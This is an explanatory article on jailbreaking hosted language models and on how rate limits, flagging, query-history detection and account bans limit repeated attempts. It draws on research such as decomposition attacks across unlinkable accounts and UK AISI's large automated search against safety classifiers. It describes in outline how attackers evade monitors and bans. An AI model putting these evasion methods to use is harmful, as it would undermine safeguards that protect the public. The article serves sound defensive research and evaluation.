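# Rate limits, account bans and query-history detection as limits on jailbreak attempts

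## What a jailbreak test counts and what a running service can see

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to write replies. Its developers also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway. Some wrap the request in a story or translate it into a little-used language. Others add a string of characters that a search program found by trial and error.

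Most people use the strongest models as a service hosted by a company, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) or Anthropic (which makes Claude). They send queries to computers the company controls through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program call another. Because every query passes through these computers, the company can do more about jailbreaks than train the model to refuse. It can limit how many queries an account sends in a given time, search the account's past queries for signs of an attack, and close the account. People who work on AI security disagree about how far these measures limit jailbreaking, partly because the usual tests leave them out.

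### Attack success rate

Researchers rate a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it gets the model to answer within a stated number of attempts. Each attempt is a single query. The researchers run the attack on a list of harmful requests and pass the model's replies to a judge, which may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, or another language model with scoring instructions.

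A jailbreak test's score depends heavily on the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common measure, which counts a request as answered if any one of the replies passes the judge. By this measure, an attack that works once in a hundred tries scores 1% with one attempt per request and about 60% with ninety, if the tries are independent. The same team showed the effect on a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They sent it 50 harmful requests in plain wording, and a language-model judge found no answers among the replies. When they sent each request 100 times in the same plain wording, the judge counted half of them as answered. Part of that rise may be error, since some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a bad reply for an answer.

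Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity. Their analogy is a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They say the quantity is defined partly by the conditions of the attack, meaning the attacker's constraints, resources and information. Whether the service can cut the attacker off is one such condition. Most published success rates come from per-request tests, which judge each query alone and never penalise the tester for earlier ones.

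In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke most of the twelve published defences they tested, with success rates above 90%. They gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to learn whether a defence holds at all, not how much effort it takes to break. One older attack they mention needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune one short string of text. Testing with such large resources is a fair way to probe a model and its filters, but it doesn't show what happens to an attacker who has to send the queries from an account.

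### The path of one query

Take a harmful request that a user sends through a paid API account.

Before a query arrives, the company already has the sender's account name, usually a payment method, and a record of earlier use. OpenAI also requires an identity or age check for some accounts. The company can turn people away at this point or limit their access. According to *Rate limits*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, new organisations may start with lower limits that rise as they build up a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. This kind of screening is harder when a query comes through somebody else's app, because the company deals only with the app's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* therefore recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that does not reveal the person's name. OpenAI can then block one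 end user and leave the rest of the app running.

The next check is the rate limit, which applies to volume, not content. The company counts the requests and the amount of text that the account sends per minute. Above the cap, it returns an error, often with the number of seconds to wait. The caps are high because ordinary business customers need them to be. Anthropic lets an organisation on its lowest standard tier send between 1,000 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, so 1,000 jailbreak attempts fit inside one minute. That tier's spending cap of $500 a month would stop a long campaign well before the rate limit did.

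Then an input check estimates how likely this one query is to break the rules. The check is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and suspect. The company has several options short of blocking the query. OpenAI may withhold the reply from the user until further checks pass. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions behind the scenes to steer the model's answer and, in a narrow set of cases, stopping the answer.

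If the query gets through, the model either answers or refuses. The model ordinarily receives only the current conversation, so a user who has just failed twenty times can open a new one and try again without the model seeing those failures. The company can change that by tying the model's behaviour to the account. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it rates as higher risk, and the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from them.

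An output check examines what the model writes. It can reveal more than the input check, because the answer to a disguised request may look harmful even when the request looks innocent. It can also stop a reply partway through. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns some developers that they may get an error mid-reply.

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, replies and classifier results from its API for up to 30 days to enforce its policies. Without this log, it would see each query separately and have no history to review. Some business customers, often for legal or security reasons, have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts or the replies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos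 5 models. OpenAI has begun to offer an alternative. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related interactions in storage for which the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

Software or staff review interactions later, over hours or days. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which helps it find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. At this stage the company can compare accounts and act on the account itself.

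### Flags, errors and delay

The input and output checks on this path are usually stateless, meaning they examine only the current query or conversation. If someone sends the same text a hundred times, the check runs separately each time, and a narrow miss on one try has no effect on the next. Stateful detection compares a query with earlier ones, from the same account or from all accounts.

The argument for stateful detection is that one query carries little information. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, points out that a prompt that trips a filter could come from a curious researcher, a typing error or the first probe of a jailbreak. A whole session provides more evidence, such as repeated refusals and queries spaced too regularly for a human typist. Lee's data are simulated because no company has published labelled records of real attacks, so they make the argument plausible but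 don't confirm it.

A flagged query is one that the service's own checks mark as a likely violation. A false positive is a harmless query or user flagged by mistake, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries or users that are flagged. Even a low rate matters here because attacks are rare. Lee assumes that one query in 10,000 is malicious, a deliberately low figure. A check with a false-positive rate of 1% would then flag about 100 harmless queries for every malicious one, and at 5% it would flag about 500. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity, uses both rates: 5% to compare results with earlier work, and 1% as closer to real deployment, where false alarms matter more.

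At those rates, fewer than one flag in a hundred comes from an attacker, so a company that banned accounts after a single flag would mostly ban harmless users. Companies count flags instead. Anthropic, for example, has tied warnings for API customers to thresholds for the number of violations across the whole account. Counting helps if false flags occur at random, since a harmless user will rarely collect many. It helps much less with people whose harmless work regularly resembles an attack, and OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks sometimes flag legitimate security research.

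Detection delay is the time, or the number of queries, between the first attack query and the service's response. An input check that blocks the first query has no delay. OpenAI describes a slower process for dangerous requests to GPT-5 and later models. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. The same delay in time can allow very different numbers of queries. In one hour, a person who types one query a minute sends 60, while a script running at 1,000 a minute sends 60,000.

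The company may also identify attackers late or wrongly. Lee trained a detector on the simulated sessions and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 against the true labels, but only 0.313 against simulated versions of the delayed and noisy labels a real enforcement team would have. If real labels resemble the simulated ones, a good detector can score poorly when a company tests it against its own labels.

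What the user feels depends on the response:

- A refusal costs one query. The user can reword the request and send it again at once.
- A throttle slows the account down, so the user pays in waiting time and keeps everything else.
- A suspension takes access away for a period, after which the account works again.
- A ban closes the account for good, unless the user wins an appeal.

Account enforcement covers what a service does to an account over time, including warnings, throttles, suspensions and bans, but not the refusal of a single request. It also includes stricter filtering. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and lift them after a period with few or no violations.

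### Two people and the same 1,000 queries

Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, for 1,000 queries in all. The model runs on the tester's own machine or behind an account that nobody will close, so every query gets a reply. Refusals take a little time, but the tester learns from them which wordings to drop. If 20 of the 50 requests eventually yield an answer, the tester reports an attack success rate of 40%.

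A user of a hosted service now sends the same queries in the same order, from an account linked to their name and card number. Suppose the service suspends the account after 60 queries, most of them flagged. By then the user has finished the third request and has not tried the other 47. The tester's 40% is still correct, but it doesn't describe this user's chances, which depend on how many attempts they make before the suspension and how likely each one is to work.

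A user of a running service can sometimes face no more consequences for failed attempts than the tester did. This happens when the jailbreak wording deceives the input and output checks as well as the model, because the service can act only on what it detects. Speed has a similar effect. If a script finishes all 1,000 queries in a minute and the service reviews its logs the next day, the user has the answers before anyone acts, and a ban only prevents further queries. Even a quick ban leaves the user free to wait, look for another account, or work out the wording on another model before querying this one, so the ban's value depends on how much time, effort and money those options take.

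### Models that anyone can download

None of this applies to a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them and a short description of the model's structure can run the model. Nguyen and colleagues ran one such model, Llama 2, themselves and sent it 50 requests 100 times each. Those 5,000 queries did not go through an account or a rate limit, and Meta received no log of them.

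A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but anyone who has the file can study them for as long as they like. Nasr and colleagues call this white-box access, meaning that the attacker can observe the model's internal states and calculate how each small change to the input shifts the output. A company that hosts a downloadable model for paying customers can still check their queries and close their accounts, but a banned customer can download the model and continue at home.

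## Three views on whether account enforcement counts as robustness

When people can use a model only through an account, a tester's success rate can differ greatly from a real user's chance of success. Researchers disagree about which of the two measures robustness, or how well a defence withstands deliberate attacks. Some want every test to give the attacker as many attempts as it takes. Others want tests to penalize the attacker for each attempt that the service catches. A recent paper questions whether a service can penalize attackers much if it can't tell which accounts belong to the same person.

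Much of this argument predates chatbots and began with image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "dog" or "nudity". In an evasion attack, someone alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier sends many altered versions and notes the label returned for each, much as a jailbreaker keeps rewording a refused request.

### Give the attacker ample attempts

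Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a defence should be judged by how it performs against the strongest possible attacker, whose "computational budget is not artificially restricted". In image classification, variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues see the same thing happening with language models, and they attribute it to poor testing. Researchers often test their own defences against a fixed list of old jailbreaks or a weak, generic search, and treat the failure of those attacks as a sign of strength. A real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

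Nasr and colleagues take this standard from computer security, where a defender normally assumes that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Good encryption meets the standard because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They accept that level of difficulty as protection, but they don't accept a defence that a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break in 24 hours.

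The same reasoning applies to bans. If a banned attacker can return for the price of another account, the ban is a modest expense, like the 24 hours of computing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), who want tests to count bans, concede in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that attackers can get round suspensions and bans by buying several accounts.

A single success may also be all the attacker needs. A jailbreak is text, so whoever finds one can reuse it or pass it on. If the wording works for many harmful requests, the attacker has to search only once and still has the wording after a ban. When Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with software, they similarly counted a scenario as broken if any one participant broke it.

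Their attackers had the following resources:

- Depending on the test, the attacker had full access to the model's internals, or saw the replies together with the probabilities behind them, or saw only the replies. Against one defence, the researchers also used the older string-tuning attack.
- One automated attacker was a language model without safety training. It wrote a prompt, received the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per request, or 160 attempts. The researchers retrained it as it went along, and gave it the part of the defence's own paper that explains how the defence works.
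- Another automated attacker kept a pool of earlier prompts and rewrote the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Where the defence included a detector, the attacker also received the detector's verdict and confidence score.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the model's reasoning as it handled their text, and after a failure they could press a button and try again.

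A script can easily send 160 or even 800 queries, so a rate limit high enough for business customers would hardly slow these attackers. The test conditions are generous to attackers because failed attempts have no consequences, as in other per-request tests.

The study tested only two of its twelve defences against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in a document or web page to hijack a model working for someone else. The 800-query search and the human competition were both part of the prompt injection tests. Leaving bans out makes particular sense for prompt injection, because the malicious text reaches the service through the victim's account. The case for doing so is weaker for jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker has to use an account they control.

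Even someone who values bans has a further reason to leave them out of robustness tests. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a defence robust. At best, the testers try as hard as they can to break it and fail. If the provider bans their accounts partway through, a low success rate could mean either that the model resists the attack or only that the testers ran out of accounts.

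### Count what it costs to be caught

Six years earlier, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) had objected to a different assumption in the same field, that a defence must judge each input separately. A company that hosts its classifier also has the record of earlier queries, so it can look for signs that someone is building an attack, even when no single image reveals it.

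Chen and colleagues imagine a service that requires an account. Attackers can open any number of accounts, but each one needs something such as a valid credit card, a phone number or a fee. When the service detects an attack in progress, it cancels the account, and the attacker has to open another. Robustness is then the number of accounts an attacker uses up before succeeding. By this measure, a defence can be worth having even if every attack eventually succeeds, as long as attackers use up enough accounts first. A per-request test that measures attack success rate would score the same defence at zero.

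Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They argue that an attacker should try to minimise

cost = (all queries × *c*₀) + (flagged queries × *c*_flagged)

where *c*₀ is the cost of sending any query and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of one that the service flags. The first is usually tiny. Their example is Facebook, where a user can upload 1,000 pictures in one album. The second covers suspensions, bans and blocked internet addresses, and is much larger. Earlier research had ranked attacks by the total number of queries alone, which amounts to setting *c*_flagged at zero.

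To see why the ranking matters, suppose one attack takes 1,000 queries, of which the service flags 600, and another takes 5,000, of which it flags 100. The first is five times better by total queries, but the second is cheaper if each flag adds more than eight times the cost of an ordinary query. A company that tested its defences only against the first would then be preparing for an attack that a careful attacker wouldn't choose.

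This formula counts a query as flagged if the classifier flags it, whatever the picture shows. A puppy photograph flagged by mistake counts against the attacker as much as a flagged offensive picture. An offensive picture that passes adds almost nothing to the attacker's total, which gives attackers a reason to learn as much as they can from queries that pass.

Debenedetti and colleagues don't claim to know the true costs, which vary from one service to another. They ask researchers to report total queries and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply their own prices. The price of a flagged query depends partly on how many flags a service allows before it closes an account. If an account costs $10 and the service closes it after 50 flags, each flagged query costs the attacker about 20 cents. If the service closes it after five, each costs $2.

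In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that reviewers hold defences to a near-impossible standard and let attacks assume almost anything. They trace this to a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which contains the rule "It is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". Under that rule, Eykholt and colleagues say, researchers treat the model as if nothing surrounded it, and the defender gets one chance to build a defence into the model but can't watch for attacks, respond to them or lock anybody out.

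Eykholt and colleagues examine one published attack to show how much such assumptions can hide. Hospitals can use software to look for staff who open patient records without good reason. The attack lets a nurse or doctor conceal a visit to a record by making other requests around it, and it assumes that this person can inspect the detection model's internals. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get hold of a model that the IT department runs, and why nobody would notice. The attacker also needs to know much of the hospital's access log. Knowing 30% of one week's entries would mean knowing about 24,700, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would know of 140. An attacker with helpers in the IT department could bypass the detector altogether.

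They also looked at four incidents and security exercises outside the research literature, including one in which fraudsters fed fake faces to a Chinese tax system. In each case the attacker could send unlimited queries, either to the real system or to a copy. Eykholt and colleagues regard this as a failure to apply ordinary security, which a defender could fix.

Those who count account enforcement as robustness compare it to logging in. A website locks an account after too many wrong passwords, and nobody expects the password to survive unlimited guessing. A bank card's four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values and would fail any test that allowed ample attempts, yet it works because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong guesses.

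The comparison only partly applies to jailbreaks. Blocking a card stops the thief from reaching the money, but a banned jailbreaker can reach the same model from any other account and use what they learned from failed attempts. The lockout argument therefore needs the assumption, which Chen and colleagues stated explicitly, that another account costs something.

In reply to the objection that attackers will adapt, Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker has to guess where a limit lies to stay under it, for example how many past queries the service compares with each new one. An attacker who guesses too low gets caught, and the service can then tighten its checks, while one who guesses too high wastes time and money on harmless filler queries. Even where monitoring doesn't stop an attack, it gives the company time to react. Eykholt and colleagues accept that none of this helps against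 an attacker who arrives with a finished attack, which the model itself has to withstand.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reached a similar position by developing an attack. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, its researchers Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe an automated search for jailbreaks that is hard to stop by checking single conversations. The search triggers many flags along the way, so they call on companies to add "batch-level monitoring", which examines many queries together. They advise companies to accept that individual checks will sometimes fail and to design the whole system to remain secure when that happens.

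Davies and colleagues ran the search on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. They write that repeated flags would likely get a standard account banned, though they didn't run the search under enforcement. Their work is good evidence of a weakness in the filters, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could have finished the same search.

### Ask who is sending the queries

Bans and query histories apply to individual accounts, but an attacker or group of attackers may use several. Eykholt and colleagues themselves note that if a service keeps a separate history for each user, attackers can open many accounts and send one suspicious query from each. The service then has to compare queries across all users, and may mistake unrelated customers for one attacker.

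*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) centres on this problem. It studies attacks in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. Checking one request at a time can't stop this, because ordinary users ask for the same pieces. A service that keeps a history can stop it, but only if it groups the requests correctly. The attack passes if the service files one attacker's requests under several users, and harmless people get blocked if it files several users' requests under one, because together they look like an attacker.

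Suppose one account asks for a program that searches folders, another for one that compresses files, and a third for one that uploads them. Each request is ordinary, but together the programs could make a tool for stealing data. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one thief, and if nothing else connects them, the service's records are identical in both cases. Better software for understanding the requests wouldn't help, because the service already knows what each account asked for but has no record of where the answers went. Sun and colleagues write that stored history can preserve evidence that ties accounts together, but "it cannot create that signal from request similarity alone". They prove a version of this for any defence that works only from what passes through the service.

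Repeated attempts put the defender at a greater disadvantage, because the attacker learns something from each blocked or allowed request about which wordings and accounts get through. The defender doesn't learn whether a block stopped an attacker or an ordinary customer, so it can't correct its mistakes in the same way.

Sun and colleagues accept that a monitor can stop a decomposition attack when it sees all the requests for one task together, and they say that earlier successes in the field depended on this condition. They recommend getting evidence from outside the text of the queries, or making it harder to create new identities and try repeatedly. They mention payment, rate limits, reputation and reliable ways of linking accounts, and add that such measures reduce access and privacy. They think anyone who claims that a history-based defence works should say which unit it adds up queries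 over, why that unit matches the people who share answers, what happens after a block, and what it takes to get a new identity.

Decomposition is close to the worst case for account enforcement, because none of the requests needs to raise a flag. Most jailbreak searches do raise flags, so each account an attacker uses is at risk even if the service never connects it to the others. The argument still applies to these searches, because an unlinkable account starts with a clean record. If a service bans people at the fiftieth flag, each new account allows 49 more flagged attempts.

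### Where the disagreement lies

Some researchers have co-written papers that take different positions. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018 rule against restricting the attacker, the 2019 proposal to count accounts, the 2023 cost formula and the 2025 argument for assuming that attackers have ample resources. David Wagner also co-wrote the 2018 and 2019 papers, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the 2023 and 2025 papers.

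There is no contradiction if the papers answer different questions. Someone choosing between two filters wants to know which is harder to fool, and bans would blur the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether an outsider could get dangerous help from a running service has to ask what happens to the outsider's account. Nor do they disagree about whether attackers adapt. Chen and colleagues tried their own detector against attackers who knew how it worked and disguised their queries. The dispute is over whether further attempts are cheap enough to treat as free, and that depends on five questions:

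- Can the service recognise attack queries? Chen and colleagues rely on the resemblance between successive queries in an image attack, and Davies and colleagues on the flags that a long search leaves behind. In a decomposition attack, each query may look like an ordinary customer's.
- How soon does a ban come? Chen and colleagues suggest cancelling the account at once, or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which one gave them away. The delay hides how the detector works, but it also gives the attacker extra queries.
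- What does a new account cost? For Chen and colleagues it costs at least a card, a phone number or a fee. Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who can keep obtaining identities that the service can't connect. The cost therefore depends on how well the company links new accounts to old ones as well as on the price of opening one.
- What can the attacker do off the service? Chen and colleagues say that their approach cannot, by definition, detect an attack that somebody has worked out entirely elsewhere. Decomposition moves a different step out of sight, since the attacker puts the answers together at home.
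- What do ordinary users pay? A stricter service blocks more harmless requests and closes more innocent accounts. Keeping queries for comparison is a risk to privacy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and identity checks shut out people who can't or won't complete them.

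## What published jailbreak tests assume about accounts and limits

Researchers who test jailbreaks usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker and the defender can see and do. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of published jailbreaks, defences and benchmarks, includes one. An attacker without access to the model's internals can send prompts through the API, read the replies (including refusals), reword the prompts and try again. A defender without that access can filter or alter incoming prompts and outgoing replies. The threat model includes no account that the attacker could lose, and no way for the defender to act against the person sending the prompts.

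Tests that ignore the attacker's account make attacks look easier than they may be. Xu and colleagues call prompt-only attacks a "broad, low-barrier threat" because an attacker needs only the public API or chat window to probe and iterate. Of the 34 attacks they list, 24 need repeated feedback from the target model, so on a hosted service they leave a trail of queries in the company's log. They also point out that many attacks recycle fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. Their scoring leaves this out and measures an attack's overhead only in elapsed time and tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

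Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them evaluate attacks by success rate alone. Their comparison also covers the stability of results, the cost of running an attack and the reliability of judges, but not flagged queries, rate limits or bans. Yet half of the ten models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are available only through a company's API, where all three can apply.

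### Attempts allowed per request

Many tests limit the attacker, but the researchers choose the limit and apply it to each harmful request separately. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight well-known attacks with the limits below. The attacks date from 2023 or 2024 and are now outdated, though the test settings are from 2026. The researchers tested three models that anyone can download and ran them locally. They mention no rate limits, flags or bans.

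| Attack | Replies from the target per harmful request | Work outside that count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (2023) | 1 | None |
| In-context attack (2023) | 1 | None |
| Low-resource languages (2023) | 4 | Translation in both directions |
| Persuasive prompts (2024) | 5 | Another model rewords the request |
| PAIR (2023) | Up to 9 | Other models rewrite the prompts and judge the replies |
| Rewriting (2024) | Up to 25 | The target also rewrites prompts and checks for refusals |
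| AutoDAN (2023) | 1 | A search of 100 rounds, with 256 candidate prompts in each |
| GCG (2023) | 1 | A search of 250 rounds, with 512 candidate strings in each |

The middle column is a poor guide to how much work an attacker has to do. It lists one reply for GCG, the string-tuning attack that Nasr and colleagues mention, but that reply comes after a search through as many as 128,000 candidate strings. The search needs the model's internals, so nobody outside the company can run it directly on a hosted model. Rewriting has the highest count, 25, but it sends the target more than 25 queries because the target also does the rewriting.

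Other researchers set quite different limits. *PAPILLON* (2024), now also dated, describes an automated attack that stops after 100 queries per request, in line with earlier studies. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) argues against any fixed cap. Its attack eventually succeeded on all 40 models tested, but on 30 of them at least one request took more than 30 rounds, beyond the budget of the rival attacks. The hardest request took 926 rounds. A cap would have counted such requests as failures and, on this view, understated the attack's success. For a hosted model, though, the uncapped score assumes that the account stays open through hundreds of failed rounds.

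Some recent attacks need few queries. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own method, and 9.5 and 11.7 for two rivals that also work through a conversation. Another attack, which targeted GPT-4, took 40 to 50. These totals include some calls to helper models, so the company running the target model would see fewer. The targets included a hosted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the averages hold on ordinary accounts, an attacker could get an answer before the company had seen enough to justify a ban. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, the public list that Nguyen and colleagues also used, and companies may guard those topics less closely than biological weapons.

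These limits are mostly based on computation. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) calls its cap on attempts realistic because each extra attempt takes more queries and computation. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reruns published attacks under common conditions, warns that success rates alone can't compare attacks with very different budgets, so it also reports the average number of tokens per query as a measure of the resources used. Token counts don't show whether a query was flagged.

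A per-request cap also resets with each new harmful request, whereas flags on an account add up. In the rewriting test, the attacker can collect up to 1,250 replies across the 50 harmful requests.

### How far extra attempts change the results

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each could make. On Vicuna, one of the three models tested, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, while rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five replies per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. They had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change. Still, a company whose accounts lasted only a few attempts would have prepared for the wrong attack if it had relied on the first result.

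The basic arithmetic is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack that works once in a hundred tries has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and about a 98% chance in 400. These percentages assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which isn't exactly true of real attacks, since many use each failure to improve the next attempt and some requests are harder than others. The researcher chooses the number of attempts, *K*, in a per-request test, but on a running service it depends partly on when the company intervenes.

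The result of Nguyen and colleagues' repeat test on Llama 2, with 100 tries per plainly worded request, depended heavily on who was judging:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model with scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | About 42% |

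In one worked example, the judge scoring the replies wrongly passes 1% of failed ones. With 50 tries per request and independent errors, the test would count about 39.5% of requests as answered even if the model had answered none. The scores may therefore overstate how much each extra attempt helps an attacker who wants a usable answer.

The gain also varies with the model. *ContextualJailbreak* tested different attempt caps on four downloadable models. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, doubling the cap from 10 attempts to 20 added very little, since most requests that would ever succeed had already done so. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, most of the improvement came between 10 and 50 attempts. *ContextualJailbreak* concludes that limiting attempts protects stronger models considerably and weaker ones hardly at all. This is useful but indirect support for account enforcement, because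 no company was enforcing anything in the test and the cap applied to each request separately.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of successes against number of attempts instead of a single rate. Readers interested in the model alone could look at the result for the highest number of attempts, while those who knew roughly how many attempts an account can make before it is banned could look at the result for that number.

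Human testers often report time instead. Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have found jailbreaks for every leading model, but that the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He puts the effort at about five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Hours give a fair idea of the labour an attacker needs, but they can't be converted into flags, because a tester might spend seven hours on thirty careful prompts or on thousands of scripted ones.

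### UK AISI's search against two classifiers

The automated search by Davies and colleagues used far more queries than any of the caps above allow. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI's summary of the work, it took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check Claude's input and output for weapons-related material. Against GPT-5's input classifier, it took about 800,000 queries and $210. Both searches produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful questions, including ones not used in the search.

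The researchers scored answers to difficult biology questions by checking for specific technical details. The jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers scored 25.5% on average, and 68% with some basic prompting. The one against OpenAI's scored 75.6%. When the researchers tried each question 50 times and kept the best answer, the three scores rose to 39.9%, 80.4% and 94.3%. Repeated attempts therefore help even after a jailbreak is finished, but by then most of its queries should pass the classifier without being flagged, so a company that relies on bans has to act while the attacker is still searching for the jailbreak.

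The queries cost at most a twentieth of a cent each, so an ordinary customer's rate and spending limits might not block them. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 1,000 requests a minute, or 660,000 in 11 hours. That many queries would cost at most $330, below the tier's monthly spending cap of $500. The remaining obstacles would be detection and bans, and the accounts in this test were exempt from bans.

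The researchers, who have worked closely with both companies, think the companies would probably ban a standard account, but nobody tested this. UK AISI doesn't say in the summary how many queries an ordinary account could have made. The search could cost an outsider close to $330 if enforcement is slow, or many times that if the attacker needs a steady supply of accounts.

The query cost also excludes labour. The attack took months of research and development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, who may have smaller query budgets and less time. Both companies have since added defences against this attack, so the figures describe the systems as they were during the test.

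### Anthropic's public challenge

A year earlier, human testers had attacked the same family of classifiers in a public demo, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In all, 13,960 people took part and held more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic counted as serious the 339 participants who got past at least one question. They spent an estimated 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats, or nearly 900 each on average.

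Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and paid the four $55,000 in total. It doesn't report how many blocked attempts the four made or when they joined, so it is unclear whether bans would have changed the result.

It is also unclear whether participants risked their accounts. Anthropic doesn't say, and neither does *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which hosted the challenge. The circumstances suggest they didn't, since Anthropic had invited them to attack a demo and was offering prizes. Anthropic listed two ways in which the demo was easier to attack than a system in real use. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions.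 Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, but in real use it could watch for users who repeatedly set them off, investigate those users and update the classifiers.

The demo followed a smaller contest with a prototype that refused too many harmless requests for normal use. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. None succeeded. Active participants were those who sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked, so if the company had closed accounts at the third block, it would have closed all of theirs.

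### Why companies exempt testers

A contest like that can't work if the company bans participants for repeated failed attempts, and companies want people to find the flaws in their safeguards. Anthropic's rewards have grown from $15,000 in the prototype contest to a maximum of $25,000 in the programme described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and $35,000 in the current one. The $25,000 programme gave participants early access to the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have also broadly welcomed crowdsourced searches for ways round AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

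Testers also want permission in writing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company act against an account on suspicion of a violation, and a researcher's jailbreak attempts look much like anyone else's. Anthropic's general policy for reporting technical flaws excludes red-teaming (attacking a system to test it), so it doesn't protect jailbreakers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) authorises red-teaming by people the company accepts. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access, for that purpose only, to a test version of the latest model and its classifiers. The terms don't expressly promise that testers will keep their accounts, though the arrangement would make little sense if ordinary enforcement applied.

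Testing without account enforcement also makes results easier to reproduce. A researcher who repeats an experiment on a downloaded model can fix the version, settings and random seed. Nguyen and colleagues ask testers to record all of these, along with stopping rules, failed calls and retries. Enforcement is much harder to hold constant because companies keep many of the details secret and change them. Two teams using the same attack might also lose their accounts at different points because of their earlier activity or payment details.

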